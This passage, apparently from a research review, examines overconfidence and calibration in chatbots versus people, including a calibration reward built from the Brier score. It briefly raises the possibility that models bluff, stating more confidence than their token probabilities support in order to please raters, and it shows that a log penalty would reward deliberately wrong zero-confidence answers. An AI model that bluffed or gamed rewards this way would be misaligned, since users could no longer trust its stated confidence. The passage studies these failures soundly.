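Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, collected both judgments from people and from chatbots in five studies. The participants predicted American football games and Oscar winners, identified sketches, and answered two sets of two-option questions. One set was trivia, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The other was about life at an unnamed university. The table gives results for these two sets. For the university questions,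 the researchers used newer versions of Gemini Flash and Claude Sonnet.

| | Trivia, correct | Trivia, estimated afterwards | University, correct | University, estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52% | 44% | 52% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 78% | 54% | 76% |
| Gemini Flash | 45% | 75% | 56% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet | 73% | 68% | 64% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 60% | 62% | 47% | 58% |

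The results compare estimated scores with accuracy, and use confidence in single answers only to see how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. They do not include the comparison PMM theory needs, which is between the two judgments. The response scale allows part of this comparison for the people who answered the trivia questions. It started at 50%, so their average confidence in single answers was at least 50%, but they estimated that they had got only 44% right, a confidence-frequency effect of at least 6 points. The chatbots' estimates were all above 50%, so the scale's minimum does not show whether they had the same effect.

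The estimates also test the other part of the prediction, that people accurately judge their total score on an ordinary quiz. GPT-4o overestimated its score by 15 points on the trivia and 22 on the university questions, and Gemini Flash by 30 and 12. The two Claude models came closer. Before the sketching game, Gemini 1.5 Flash predicted that it would get 10 sketches right. It identified about one sketch in 20, but estimated afterwards that it had got 14 right. People's estimates became more accurate after they had played, while both chatbots' estimates became less accurate. According to PMM theory, people base such estimates on their experience of earlier quizzes, and a chatbot may have no comparable experience.

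The football games are the closest to a random sample, since they were all the games played in those weeks. People's estimates were too low, as the theory predicts, but only by 2 points. ChatGPT's were almost exactly right, and Google Bard's were 9 points too high. Each chatbot made only about ten sets of predictions, so both chatbots' results are uncertain.

These results leave the main prediction untested in chatbots. A proper test would use two sets of questions, such as random pairs of cities and a set that earlier models had failed. A model would answer them in blocks of 50, rate its confidence in each answer, and then estimate its score for the block. The researchers would have to remove the ratings from the conversation before asking for the estimate, because the model could otherwise average them. PMM theory predicts that the estimate will be lower than average confidence on both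 sets, about right on the failed questions and too low on the random pairs. If the estimate matches average confidence on both sets, the theory's distinction between the two judgments does not apply to the model.

### Rewarding calibration directly

If training causes much of the overconfidence, a different reward should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence q, with the reward

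reward = r − (q − r)²

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating q = p, and that reward is p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average with a confidence of 60%, but only 0.20 with a confidence of 100%. Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

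Some proper scoring rules lack this second property. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even if the model reported 50% confidence. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would score zero.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on six other sets, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

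| Training | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | Unfamiliar sets, accuracy | Unfamiliar sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

With the ordinary reward, accuracy and ECE add up to 100% on both kinds of question, so the model must have stated almost 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The base model's stated confidence was already very high (about 93% if it was overconfident throughout), so ordinary training removed what little variation there was.

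The calibration reward almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On unfamiliar questions it halved the base model's error but left an ECE of 21%. The model ranked its answers about equally well on both, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.68, but a given level of confidence no longer corresponded to the same accuracy. A temperature fitted to clear pictures fails on foggy ones in the same way. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right, more so on unfamiliar questions.

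Part of the improvement came from asking the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, its ECE on unfamiliar questions was 26%. Adding the same analysis to the model with the ordinary reward lowered its ECE only from 46% to 39%, so the reward mattered more than the prompt. But the advantage over simpler methods was modest. A second model, trained only to predict whether the first model's answers were right, reached an ECE of 24% on the unfamiliar questions.

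### Rewards and motives

Some psychologists attribute human overconfidence to motives such as wanting to think well of oneself or impress others. The closest counterpart in a chat model is a reward for responses that people like. Post-training usually includes such rewards, and overconfidence grows during it. The German students' confidence also rose when they could win a prize.

A person who wants to impress may bluff by stating more confidence than they feel. The results on the medical questions are consistent with models doing something similar, because the token probabilities reflected errors that the stated confidence did not. But bluffing cannot fully explain the models' overconfidence, because post-training also made the token probabilities less well calibrated in GPT-4 and the six open-weight models.

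The cue explanation can account for higher confidence in "own" answers without assuming self-regard. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by attributing the answer to another model and stating that the other model is right 73% of the time. If confidence rose as much as it does for the model's own answers, the cue would be enough to explain the effect.

The two kinds of explanation also imply different results when the stakes change. If a model's confidence comes from a motive, it should depend on the current reward and fall when the penalty for a confident mistake rises, whereas a habit left by earlier training could persist despite the new penalty. Researchers could test this with Kalai and colleagues' stated penalties by giving a model the same questions under several thresholds and asking for its confidence each time.
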